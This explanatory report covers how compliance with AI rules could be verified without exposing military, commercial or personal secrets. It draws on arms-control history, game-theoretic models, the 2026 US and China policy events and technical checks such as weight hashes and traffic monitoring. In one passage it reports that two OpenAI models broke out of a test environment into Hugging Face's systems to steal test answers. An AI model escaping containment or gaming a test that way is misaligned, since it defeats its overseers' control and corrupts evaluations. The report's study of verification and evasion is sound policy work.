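# Checking AI rules without exposing secrets: inspection that states and companies can accept and afford

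## What inspectors of AI need to know, and what the inspected want to hide

AI verification means checking whether a state or company follows a rule about artificial intelligence. Such rules may limit the size of the systems a developer can train, restrict which systems it can run, or require tests before release. They are worth little unless someone can check compliance, and most of the evidence is inside data centres that also hold military work, trade secrets and many people's private messages. The owners therefore have good reasons to keep inspectors out. An inspection must establish compliance while revealing as little else as possible, at a price both sides will pay.

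### Chips, training and weights

An AI chip is a processor suited to the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. One chip can do little alone, so companies install thousands of them in data centres, which are large buildings with heavy power supply and cooling. Fast cables connect the chips so that they can share one job.

That job is either training or inference. Training makes a model. To train a language model, the developer splits a huge body of text into short pieces called tokens and has the model predict each token from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software compares them with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold what the model has learned. Further training usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a grading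 program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights again. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, which doesn't change the weights.

A model's weights are expensive to produce, but they are stored as a file that can be copied. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying for its training.

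Specialists measure both training and inference in arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token the model learns from, and inference about two per weight for every token it reads or writes. The same chips can do either, which is a large part of why inspection is hard. An arms inspector can learn most of what he needs by counting the missiles in a silo field, but an AI inspector who has counted the chips still has to find out what they were used for. Satellite photographs won't help him, because the building looks much the same whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a new one.

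### Who inspects whom

The inspected party is the state or company that must show it keeps the rule, and the inspecting party is the state, international body or firm that checks. Many papers call them the Prover and the Verifier, including *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), which builds on a longer report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025). When rival states inspect each other, each is both Prover and Verifier. American inspectors would check Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors would check American ones, so each state must grant its rival's inspectors every power it demands for its own.

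When an outside evaluator inspects an AI company, only the company is being inspected, but the evaluator also has information to protect. Harack gives the example of a test of how much a model knows about biological weapons. The questions may themselves contain dangerous knowledge, and a company that saw them beforehand could train its model to pass the test without making it safer.

Inspection normally starts from a declaration, in which the inspected party states what chips it has and what it used them for. For example, it might declare that a site holds a certain number of chips and that they ran a particular model from March to May. Inspectors can then check these specific claims, which is far easier than searching a data centre for any sign of wrongdoing.

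Verification is checking whether a rule has been broken. Enforcement is responding to a breach, for example with a protest or sanctions, or preventing one. A recorder that logs traffic on a cable is used for verification, while a lock inside a chip that stops unapproved programs from running is used for enforcement. A government might accept a rival's recorder in its data centre but reject the lock, because a lock under foreign control could halt its computers in a crisis.

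Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives three examples of claims that inspectors might have to check: that certain chips do only inference and no training, that the model running on certain chips is a specific one that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification hardware, so it has a commercial interest, but the claims fairly represent what a rule on AI would require someone to establish. The firm says that its list is not definitive and that it needs guidance from governments and companies on which claims matter most.

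### Three kinds of secret

The trouble is that the best evidence for claims like these is often the very thing that the inspected party wants to hide.

Inspections could expose military secrets. To confirm that no chip was used for forbidden training, inspectors need an account of all the chips, including any used for defence work. A state may not want its rival to learn which sites serve its armed forces, because the rival would then have reason to spy on those sites in peacetime and attack them in war. Harack describes the fear more generally, saying that states expect other states to exploit weak points in their industrial and military systems.

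Commercial secrets include a model's weights and the methods used to train it. The most direct way to prove that a site is running the approved model would be to hand over its weights for comparison, but the weights are the file a company most needs to keep secret. An inspector who reads the records of a training run could also learn which data the developer used, in what order and with what settings, and could remember much of this after leaving. Harack notes that companies fear competitors will obtain the insights behind their advantage.

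Personal secrets are mainly users' conversations. A full record of requests and answers would be strong evidence that a chip did only inference. But the record would also contain users' medical questions, legal troubles and draft letters, and those users are not represented when states or companies agree on inspections.

Amodo proposes that the parties define a narrow set of claims for outsiders to check and withhold everything else, including weights, training data, customer data, the tests themselves, and site details irrelevant to the claims. Whether a check can work under those conditions depends on the method. If it cannot, a state may well prefer no agreement to one that exposes its secrets.

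### What checking costs

States and companies may refuse an inspection because of its cost as well as to protect their secrets. Equipment has to be paid for, such as monitors on the cables, cameras and seals, or a separate guarded room with computers that both sides trust. Inspection also slows computing when chips have to encrypt or log their work, because they have less capacity left for the work itself. If checking slows a site of 100,000 chips by one per cent, the owner loses the output of 1,000 chips for as long as the inspection lasts.

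Both sides have to pay for staff. Inspectors need technical skill, and the inspected party has to provide escorts, engineers and lawyers. Companies may mind delay most, since a model that waits two months for approval earns nothing in that time while competitors advance. Harack suggests that a single verification system could save money by showing compliance with several sets of rules at once, from company standards to domestic law and treaties, which would otherwise each need their own checks.

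### Where things stood in early December 2026

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" if it ever had to, but they did not ask any company to slow down. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

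Verification matters here because, as experts told Nolan, no company can credibly slow down alone. It would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so each company needs evidence that the others have slowed too. The statement also came soon after an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which two of its models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test.

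Two months later the White House produced something more modest, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). ("Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for AI.) The White House was then still considering whether to turn the framework into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

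Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) names SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. By the same January date, each company also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. The auditor would be an inspecting party in the sense given above, though it is awkward that the inspected company hires it. The commitments do not involve foreign inspectors.

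In late September, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue that the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which otherwise agree closely. The governments will exchange views on risks and benefits, hold the next round in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would owe the other.

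US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such talks concern how each country tests its own models and give neither country a right to examine the other's.

Even the incident channel needs preparation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA for its report *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the same report, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

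Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. China's state news agency, as relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi spoke more broadly of keeping AI "under human control". This was the closest the two governments had come to a rule. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

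The wider politics were also unfavourable to inspection. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. Days earlier, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, the company's second-tier product.

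Other governments were working on AI agreements with different aims. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) mentions working groups but no inspections. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, hoped for an international safety "compact" at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. Few people knew what form it would take, and private talks were only about to begin, according to a Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*.

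No AI inspection regime between states was in force in early December 2026, and no government had publicly announced negotiations on one. The evidence is indirect. The governments' announcements of what they agreed do not include inspection, but confidential talks would not appear there. Specialists were also writing as though the work lay ahead. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take further research, testing and contact with the authorities and the industry.

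The equipment was also at an early stage. Amodo was building a pilot on a single rack of H200 chips, and another firm, Lucid Computing, was running a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes what it finds. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges the technical tools unready for use. On that view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites, and the purpose of better tools is to allow the data centres to be switched back on.

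### Two sites of 100,000 chips

We can test every method of inspection on one simple case. Two rival states, A and B, each declare one site with 100,000 AI chips. Their agreement lets the sites run approved models and forbids undeclared training above an agreed amount. Each state inspects the other's site. Both sites answer requests from the public, hold companies' model weights, and may do some work for the armed forces, so both contain all three kinds of secret.

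State A's inspectors want to know whether state B's site holds the chips it declared, whether the models running there are the approved ones, and whether any of the chips were used for training that B did not declare. They would also like to know whether B keeps more chips somewhere else, but inspecting the declared site cannot settle that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and centres on a similar rule. It limits the number of operations used in training and relies on tracking AI chips to verify the limit.

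Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H200 in a number format common in training, and real jobs achieve 40 per cent of this. The whole site then does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ a day. By the rule of thumb given earlier, training a model of a trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens requires 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which would take the whole site about five weeks.

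How closely inspectors must look depends on the agreed limit. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the entire site needs 29 days to reach it, and a state that secretly diverts 2,000 of the site's chips, or one in fifty, needs about four years with those chips. If the limit is 10²⁴ operations, the entire site reaches it in seven hours and the 2,000 chips in two weeks.

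## How to judge whether any level of inspection suits both sides

State B could answer most of state A's questions by letting A's inspectors go anywhere on its site and read any record, but a rival would then have all its secrets. If B shows the inspectors nothing, A has no reason to believe B. A designer first has to find out whether any level of access between these extremes would suit both states. If none would, there is no point in choosing equipment or drafting rules for visits.

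### Enough openness to deter, little enough to be safe

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, asked why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to limit them could leave both sides richer. They argue that states refuse inspection because inspectors would see more than whether the state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this can't be the whole answer, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting in enough inspectors to catch any cheating at once.

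In their formal model, one state may arm and the other watches it. The first state can stay closed, which leaves its rival with only spies and satellites, or open itself to inspection. The fear of discovery deters secret arming when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded, λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is what the two states together save by having an agreement. G is how much better off the arming state would be with its new weapons than under punishment, and δ, a number below one, discounts payoffs that arrive a period later. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is what cheating is worth to it. Raising τ raises the left side, so there is a minimum level of detection at which cheating is no longer worthwhile.

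The left side includes λ because Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state will want its rival to know it is armed. That assumption fits missiles better than AI, because a state that secretly trained a model might gain more by hiding it. Inspectors would then have to detect more to deter the training.

There is also a highest safe level of openness. The more the inspecting state sees, the better it would do in a war or an arms race, until it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses to be that open. An agreement with inspections is possible only if the level needed for deterrence is no higher than the highest safe level. If spies and satellites are already good enough to deter cheating, the states don't need inspections. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both states can arm and each watches the other, as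 A and B do.

In the model, if inspection leaks nothing of military use, the two states can always find an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat and even if detection isn't certain. Good enough monitoring leaves neither state weaker than it would be without a deal, and both save the cost of the race. This is a good reason to spend money on inspection methods that reveal less.

But the model treats arming only as an expense, while AI also earns money and does useful work. Coe and Vaynman concede in a note that they leave out limits on valuable civilian activity. Their example is a ban on making any motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have made limits on armies easier to check but greatly harmed the economy. A limit on AI training is partly such a restriction, so states might refuse it even if inspection were perfectly safe. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms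 Control Negotiations* argues that in arms talks generally, both sides have to be open to a deal before it is useful to ask how to enforce it.

### An example with numbers

The following example, written for this report with invented numbers, simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by looking only at what state B gains and loses.

Suppose B gains 10 from undeclared training if A misses it and loses 40 if A catches it. If A catches it with probability p, B's average gain is 10(1 − p) − 40p, or 10 − 50p, which falls to zero when p is 0.2. A therefore needs at least a 20 per cent chance of catching it to deter B. Suppose also that mutual restraint is worth 6 to B. If the access needed for 20 per cent detection leaks secrets worth 4, B gains 2 by signing and an agreement is possible. If the same access leaks secrets worth 8, B would lose 2 and won't sign. A filter that halves the leak but still gives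 the inspectors their answer would cut that loss of secrets to 4 and make an agreement possible again.

If leaks grow in proportion to detection, B could accept up to 30 per cent detection in the first case but only 15 per cent in the second, which is less than A needs.

Whether any level of inspection suits both sides depends on the stakes and on the risk of false accusations. If B expected a secret lead in AI to be worth 40 instead of 10, detection would have to reach 50 per cent. Even in the first case, inspection that thorough would leak secrets worth 10, and B would refuse. With a 5 per cent chance of a false accusation, an honest B would lose another 2 on average, which is all it stood to gain. Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their model and expect a modest number to make little difference, but they agree that frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain.

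Inspectors also need more openness when cheating is faster. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, B would need about four years to break the rule using 2,000 hidden chips. Inspectors with a one in 200 chance of noticing each month would have slightly more than a 20 per cent chance of catching B over the four years. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same chips would need only two weeks, so the inspectors would need enough access to have that 20 per cent chance within two weeks.

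### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three periods. The first covers the effort to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. UN inspectors had to verify that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, something the United States could not do alone. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

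But the United States was also trying to have Saddam overthrown. The CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with Iraqis plotting a coup. The places the inspectors most needed to see were also the most dangerous ones for Saddam to show. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office both concealed the weapons programmes and protected Saddam himself. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit that Iraq obstructed was to a site like these. Much of this evidence comes from a 2018 article by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz.

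Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections had not threatened Saddam's safety, they would have satisfied Washington and prevented the war. This goes further than the evidence, because the American government was already working to remove Saddam, and perhaps no inspection would have satisfied it. The case does show that a state with no violation to hide may still keep inspectors out. If B bars A's inspectors from one hall of its data centre, the hall might contain an illegal training run or a legal air-defence system.

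Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could check compliance. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain objected to inspection, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. It had promised to defend France against Germany, and if inspectors reported how little it had, France would stop believing the promise. A state may therefore resist inspection to hide a weakness, from its friends as much as from its enemies.

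The most encouraging case is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet missiles. In the first talks, the United States demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites either. In the second round, the Americans proposed inspectors at a single factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles. The sensor served the same purpose as the filter in the example. Soviet attitudes had also changed, as the leadership had come to suspect that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

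According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. This shows that the problem arose in some very large arms races, but not how much of the spending it caused.

### Where AI data centres fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why inspections are much more dangerous for some technologies than for others by pointing to two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look closely. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If both use it widely, a close look exposes many other things. For a rule on AI, the first property becomes how easily inspectors can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones.

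Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies, some of them twice because they changed over time, which made 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or on restricted visits |
| **Uses hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons: no agreements |

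They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", and anti-satellite weapons show why. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, so only a close inspection would reveal the spacecraft's purpose. But by the 1980s, the American armed forces relied on satellites for many kinds of work, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that disclosing information through such inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

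A civilian nuclear plant can also make material for bombs, but it is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who see all of it learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear plants, but they raised no wider military concerns. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

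Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone and efforts to control it to fail. However, they are writing about military AI systems, and their data exclude components such as microprocessors and the means of producing weapons, so data centres are not among the cases they studied. This is only slightly reassuring, because they add that most of the technologies they excluded would also be widely used and hard to tell apart.

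They judge the first property by what the technology looks like, how a state develops it, where the state deploys it, and how fast the state can convert it from one use to the other. AI data centres do badly on all four, since forbidden training can use the same halls and chips as permitted work, and switching to it mostly means loading different software. The data centres do little better on the second property, because a site like B's mixes civilian and perhaps military work.

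Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, places the most advanced computing between missile silos and biotechnology. Daley, a professor and chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, points out that a cluster of thousands of chips is a physical installation that consumes power and depends on a concentrated supply chain. A limit on how many chips a state has would be closer to a limit on missiles. But A and B have agreed to limit what the chips do, and that kind of limit is much closer to the dead zone.

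An article from NIPP, an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach, arguing that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control, which counts and caps weapons, was never designed for industrial competition over chips, energy and talent. The description of AI is fair, but nuclear inspectors also monitor an industry and its materials. The objection is stronger against a general limit on AI than against a rule about one measurable activity.

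A technology can also move from one corner of the table to another. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in the early 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think the rockets had changed. Military missiles had gone into hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites, so an observer could tell the two apart. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, B could make itself easier to inspect without new instruments by moving military computing to a separate site and keeping some halls for inference only. B would lose some flexibility, and A would still have to check that the separation was real.

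### The test ban of 1963 and the biological weapons protocol

Engineers can't look up the level of detection that a state needs. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. As Daley recounts, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and the wording of the treaty. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

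Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should tolerate. Suppose, for illustration, that the instruments recorded 50 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random. Seven visits would have a 14 per cent chance of finding a single secret test, and three would have a 6 per cent chance. A state that expected to lose ten times as much from being caught as it could gain from the test would be deterred by a risk of about 9 per cent, so seven visits would be enough and three would not. If it expected to lose twenty times as much, three would be enough. Neither government could have used seismographs to measure how much the other expected to lose or gain.

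Opponents of an agreement can exploit this kind of doubt. A large underground cavity muffles a nuclear explosion, and critics of the test ban based their arguments on the conditions that would most help a cheat, although digging such a cavity unnoticed would have been difficult. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, where some people will present every conceivable way to hide a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

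The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no standing inspection system, because negotiations on a protocol to create one failed. The technology made agreement hard, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets. But Daley warns against blaming the technology alone. The negotiators also disagreed about research on defence against biological attack and about export controls, which decide which countries may buy equipment. Even an inspection that exposed no secrets would not have settled the dispute over export controls.

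Politics can also help or hurt where the technology presents few difficulties. New START, the last binding treaty under which the United States and Russia gave each other information about their strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 (Rakotoarimanga, 2026, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). Vaynman has since published a book on the politics of arms control. According to the summary in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues that a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between enemies. A designer who finds no acceptable level of inspection today may therefore find one after an election.

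### Whether better technology removes the conflict

Better instruments might let inspectors learn more about compliance while seeing less of everything else. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, finds that this depends on where the instrument is used. Satellites help because they watch from outside and expose nothing that a rival couldn't already photograph. They also make some secrets worthless, since B gives away little by declaring a site's location if anyone can buy a picture of it. But A still needs something inside the building to learn what the chips are doing.

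For instruments inside the building, Vaynman looks for "demonstrable control", which means the inspecting state can limit what the instrument collects and prove to its host that it has done so. Human inspectors do poorly on this test because, although the host can confiscate their notes, nobody can show what they remember. A fixed camera does better, since both sides can agree on its resolution and where it points.

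Proof matters because a filter reassures the inspected state only to the extent that the state believes it is working. In the invented example, the filter cut B's loss from 8 to 4. If B thinks there is an even chance that A has secretly disabled it, B expects to lose 6, which equals the full value of restraint to B.

Yet the inspecting state may not want to explain how its instrument works, because doing so could reveal how advanced its technology is or help a cheat evade the instrument. In 1979 American officials feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secrets about their spy satellites and would use those secrets to hide missiles, which put in doubt whether the United States could verify a new treaty on strategic arms. Vaynman observes that this is less of a problem with old, familiar instruments.

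She concludes that small satellites make agreements more likely and that AI, used as a tool for inspectors, makes them less likely. One of her reasons for the conclusion about AI is that AI systems fail in strange ways and an adversary can fool them, but she was judging the systems of 2021, and newer ones are far more capable. Her other reason is that a host used to have a fair idea of which facts to hide, but once its rival can run AI over everything it collects, the host can no longer be sure which harmless-looking detail, combined with others, will reveal a secret. This second reason has grown stronger as AI has become more capable.

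Daley discusses this worry in a case much like that of A and B, an agreement that large training runs must be declared in advance and monitored. Even if B's chips send A only short summaries of their work, the summaries could show over time how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of breakdowns could show how reliable B's computers are. If A combines this information with satellite pictures, job advertisements, scientific papers and figures for electricity use, it may work out when B's next model is due or how fast B could mobilise its computing in a crisis. A can also store the summaries and analyse them again with better systems in ten years.

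So a better monitor can make an agreement less likely. B fears what A will infer and hands over less. A is then less sure that B is complying, and asks for more. Politicians in A who dislike the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand more proof, which requires more access and gives B more to fear. Daley also thinks that a state that expects a lasting and decisive advantage from being first in AI has little reason to give its rival any warning, however capable the instruments are.

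His remedy is a design requirement he calls filterability. The answer about compliance must be separable from everything else the equipment could pick up, and the inspected state must be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He wants a technical body to write down what each instrument can reveal beyond that answer, then measure how much information leaks when an inspector asks repeated questions and combines the replies with other information. There should also be limits on how long anyone keeps the data.

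Nobody has shown that this works for AI data centres. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he calls it a conjecture that the method would work against the intelligence services of a major state. No filter can control what those services learn by other means. Still, the requirement gives B something definite to test before it signs, and A can test the same equipment to see how much cheating it would miss.

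Daley wants the two countries to run such tests before their negotiating positions harden, with independent teams reproducing the results and publishing the margin of error. One precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. For AI, he proposes short rounds that can begin without a treaty. Each country could run them at home, or unofficial experts could run them together.

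## How to write a rule that needs little information to check

Two rules with the same purpose can require very different disclosures. Suppose A fears that B will train a dangerous model. If the rule is that B's site may only run finished models, A's inspectors can learn a good deal about whether B is complying from how much data passes between the chips, without reading any of it. If the rule is that B may not train a model able to help design a biological weapon, someone needs access to B's models to test them. The wording of a rule sets the minimum that B must disclose, and better instruments can bring the actual disclosure closer to that minimum.

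A checkable rule has to concern something that inspectors can measure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, restates political aims as rules about models, data and code. A limit on military AI might become a limit on training with weapons data, and a pause in development might become a ban on new models that outperform the old ones. Each restatement loses part of the original aim. For instance, a small model is often enough for a narrow military task, but the paper's methods are designed for large projects. Baker and colleagues consider writing technical rules that achieve such aims an unsolved problem.

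### The four checks

They divide verification into four checks, adapting a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants:

1. B did its declared work as stated. If B declares that certain chips trained a certain model from March to May, they really did.
2. The declared work keeps the rule. B might openly declare a model that never received the required approval and hope that A overlooks it.
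3. The known site did no other large job. B might declare half of what its chips did and keep quiet about the rest.
4. B has no large stock of hidden chips. They might be in a secret data centre, in an undeclared part of a known one, or scattered across many small buildings.

If all four are true, B cannot have broken the rule on a large scale. But a regime that can check any rule this way needs enormous declarations, including model weights, training data, training code, and users' requests and the answers to them. Baker and colleagues want this material to go only into protected computers that return a short result, such as pass or fail. B would still have to trust those computers to protect the information it most wants to keep secret.

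A narrower rule requires fewer checks. If B claims only that 8,000 particular chips served an approved model, A doesn't have to search for hidden sites or ask what the other 92,000 chips were doing.

### The weakest check

A state that intends to cheat will do so in whichever way is least likely to be detected. Suppose A has a 90 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration, an 80 per cent chance of noticing a breach in declared work, a 70 per cent chance of finding undeclared work at the known site, and a 5 per cent chance of finding a hidden site. B would build the hidden site, and the regime would have only a 5 per cent chance of catching it, well below the 20 per cent that deterred B in the earlier invented example. If A demanded B's training code and raised the 90 per cent to 99, B would have revealed a secret but would be just as likely to cheat. The designer should therefore use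 whatever disclosure B will tolerate to strengthen the weakest check.

Baker and colleagues treat this rule as an approximation. Building a secret data centre costs far more than falsifying a log, so B might falsify the log to save money, even at a higher risk of discovery. B could also split a breach between two routes. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations and B runs 6 × 10²⁵ undeclared operations at the known site and the same number at a hidden one, the total is over the limit although each part is under it. The paper's remedy is a safety margin, which here would mean checking each route for anything above half the limit.

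### Three claims about one site

B might make three claims about its site: the chips only run models and never train them, the model they serve is the one that passed its tests, and no training run has exceeded the limit.

Inspectors can check the claim that B does no training mostly through outside measurements. Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, which shows up in the traffic between them. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of methods for checking AI agreements, proposes that inspectors first observe samples of the site's ordinary work to learn which patterns of traffic and power use are harmless. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that building powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, and wants an international halt.) The parties could also cap the speed of the connections between groups of chips, which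 would hinder large training runs. None of this requires the weights or the text of users' requests, but MIRI accepts that indirect methods are hard to defend against a determined cheat.

"No training" is also less clear than it sounds. When a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, producing the attempts is inference. B could produce them at the declared site, send the results elsewhere, and adjust the weights there. The declared site would then have helped train a model without breaking the rule as worded.

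To show that it serves the tested model, B needs a hash of the weights that passed and a hash of the weights now loaded on the chips. A trusted device has to read the weights to compute the second hash, but inspectors need to see only whether the two hashes match, not users' requests or the location of any other site. They must also tie the first hash to the test itself, so they know B didn't submit a weaker model for testing. Baker and colleagues point out that questioning the public service, though simpler, would miss models B keeps for its own use, and that B might recognise the inspectors' questions and treat them differently.

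A matching hash has limits too. Any change to the file changes the hash, even if the company has only compressed the weights to run the model faster. A company that updates its model every week would need a new approval each time. The rule could allow small updates, but then someone would have to judge what counts as small. A match is also only as reassuring as the tests, which MIRI thinks are falling behind what the models can do.

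Checking the claim that no training run exceeded the limit takes the most information. An inspector who knows that the model has a trillion weights and learns that a run took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations can use the rule of thumb given earlier to work out that B used 20 trillion tokens. Inspectors also need to know where each model came from. B could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and later continue from the saved weights with another 9 × 10²⁵. Each run would be legal under a limit of 10²⁶, so the rule has to count all the training that went into a model. A therefore needs a record that links each set of weights to the set it was trained from. Hashes can provide this record, but it would also show how often B restarts training.

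### Whether one system could check everything

The wording may matter little if the same equipment can check all three claims. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network taps record the traffic, the inspected party commits to the records before it knows which ones the inspectors will choose, and isolated computers examine a random sample. Inspectors can use the same evidence to check whether chips were training and whether they ran only approved models. Amodo likewise says that some verification tools can serve several rules, while others work for only one.

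A narrow rule checked with a simple instrument leaves less to steal if the protection fails. A general system captures nearly everything, so B's secrets are safe only if the isolated computers don't leak them. But a general system also makes it easier to change the rule later, so a designer who expects frequent changes may still prefer it.

The checking method also affects what B reveals under the same rule. Shih and colleagues distinguish three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by their names, these seem to rely on people, mathematics and equipment respectively. To check that B serves the tested model, A might send an auditor to examine the records, ask for a cryptographic proof that the answers came from the approved weights, or attach a device that computes the hash. The auditor might remember other things from the visit,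 and the device has to be placed close to the weights.

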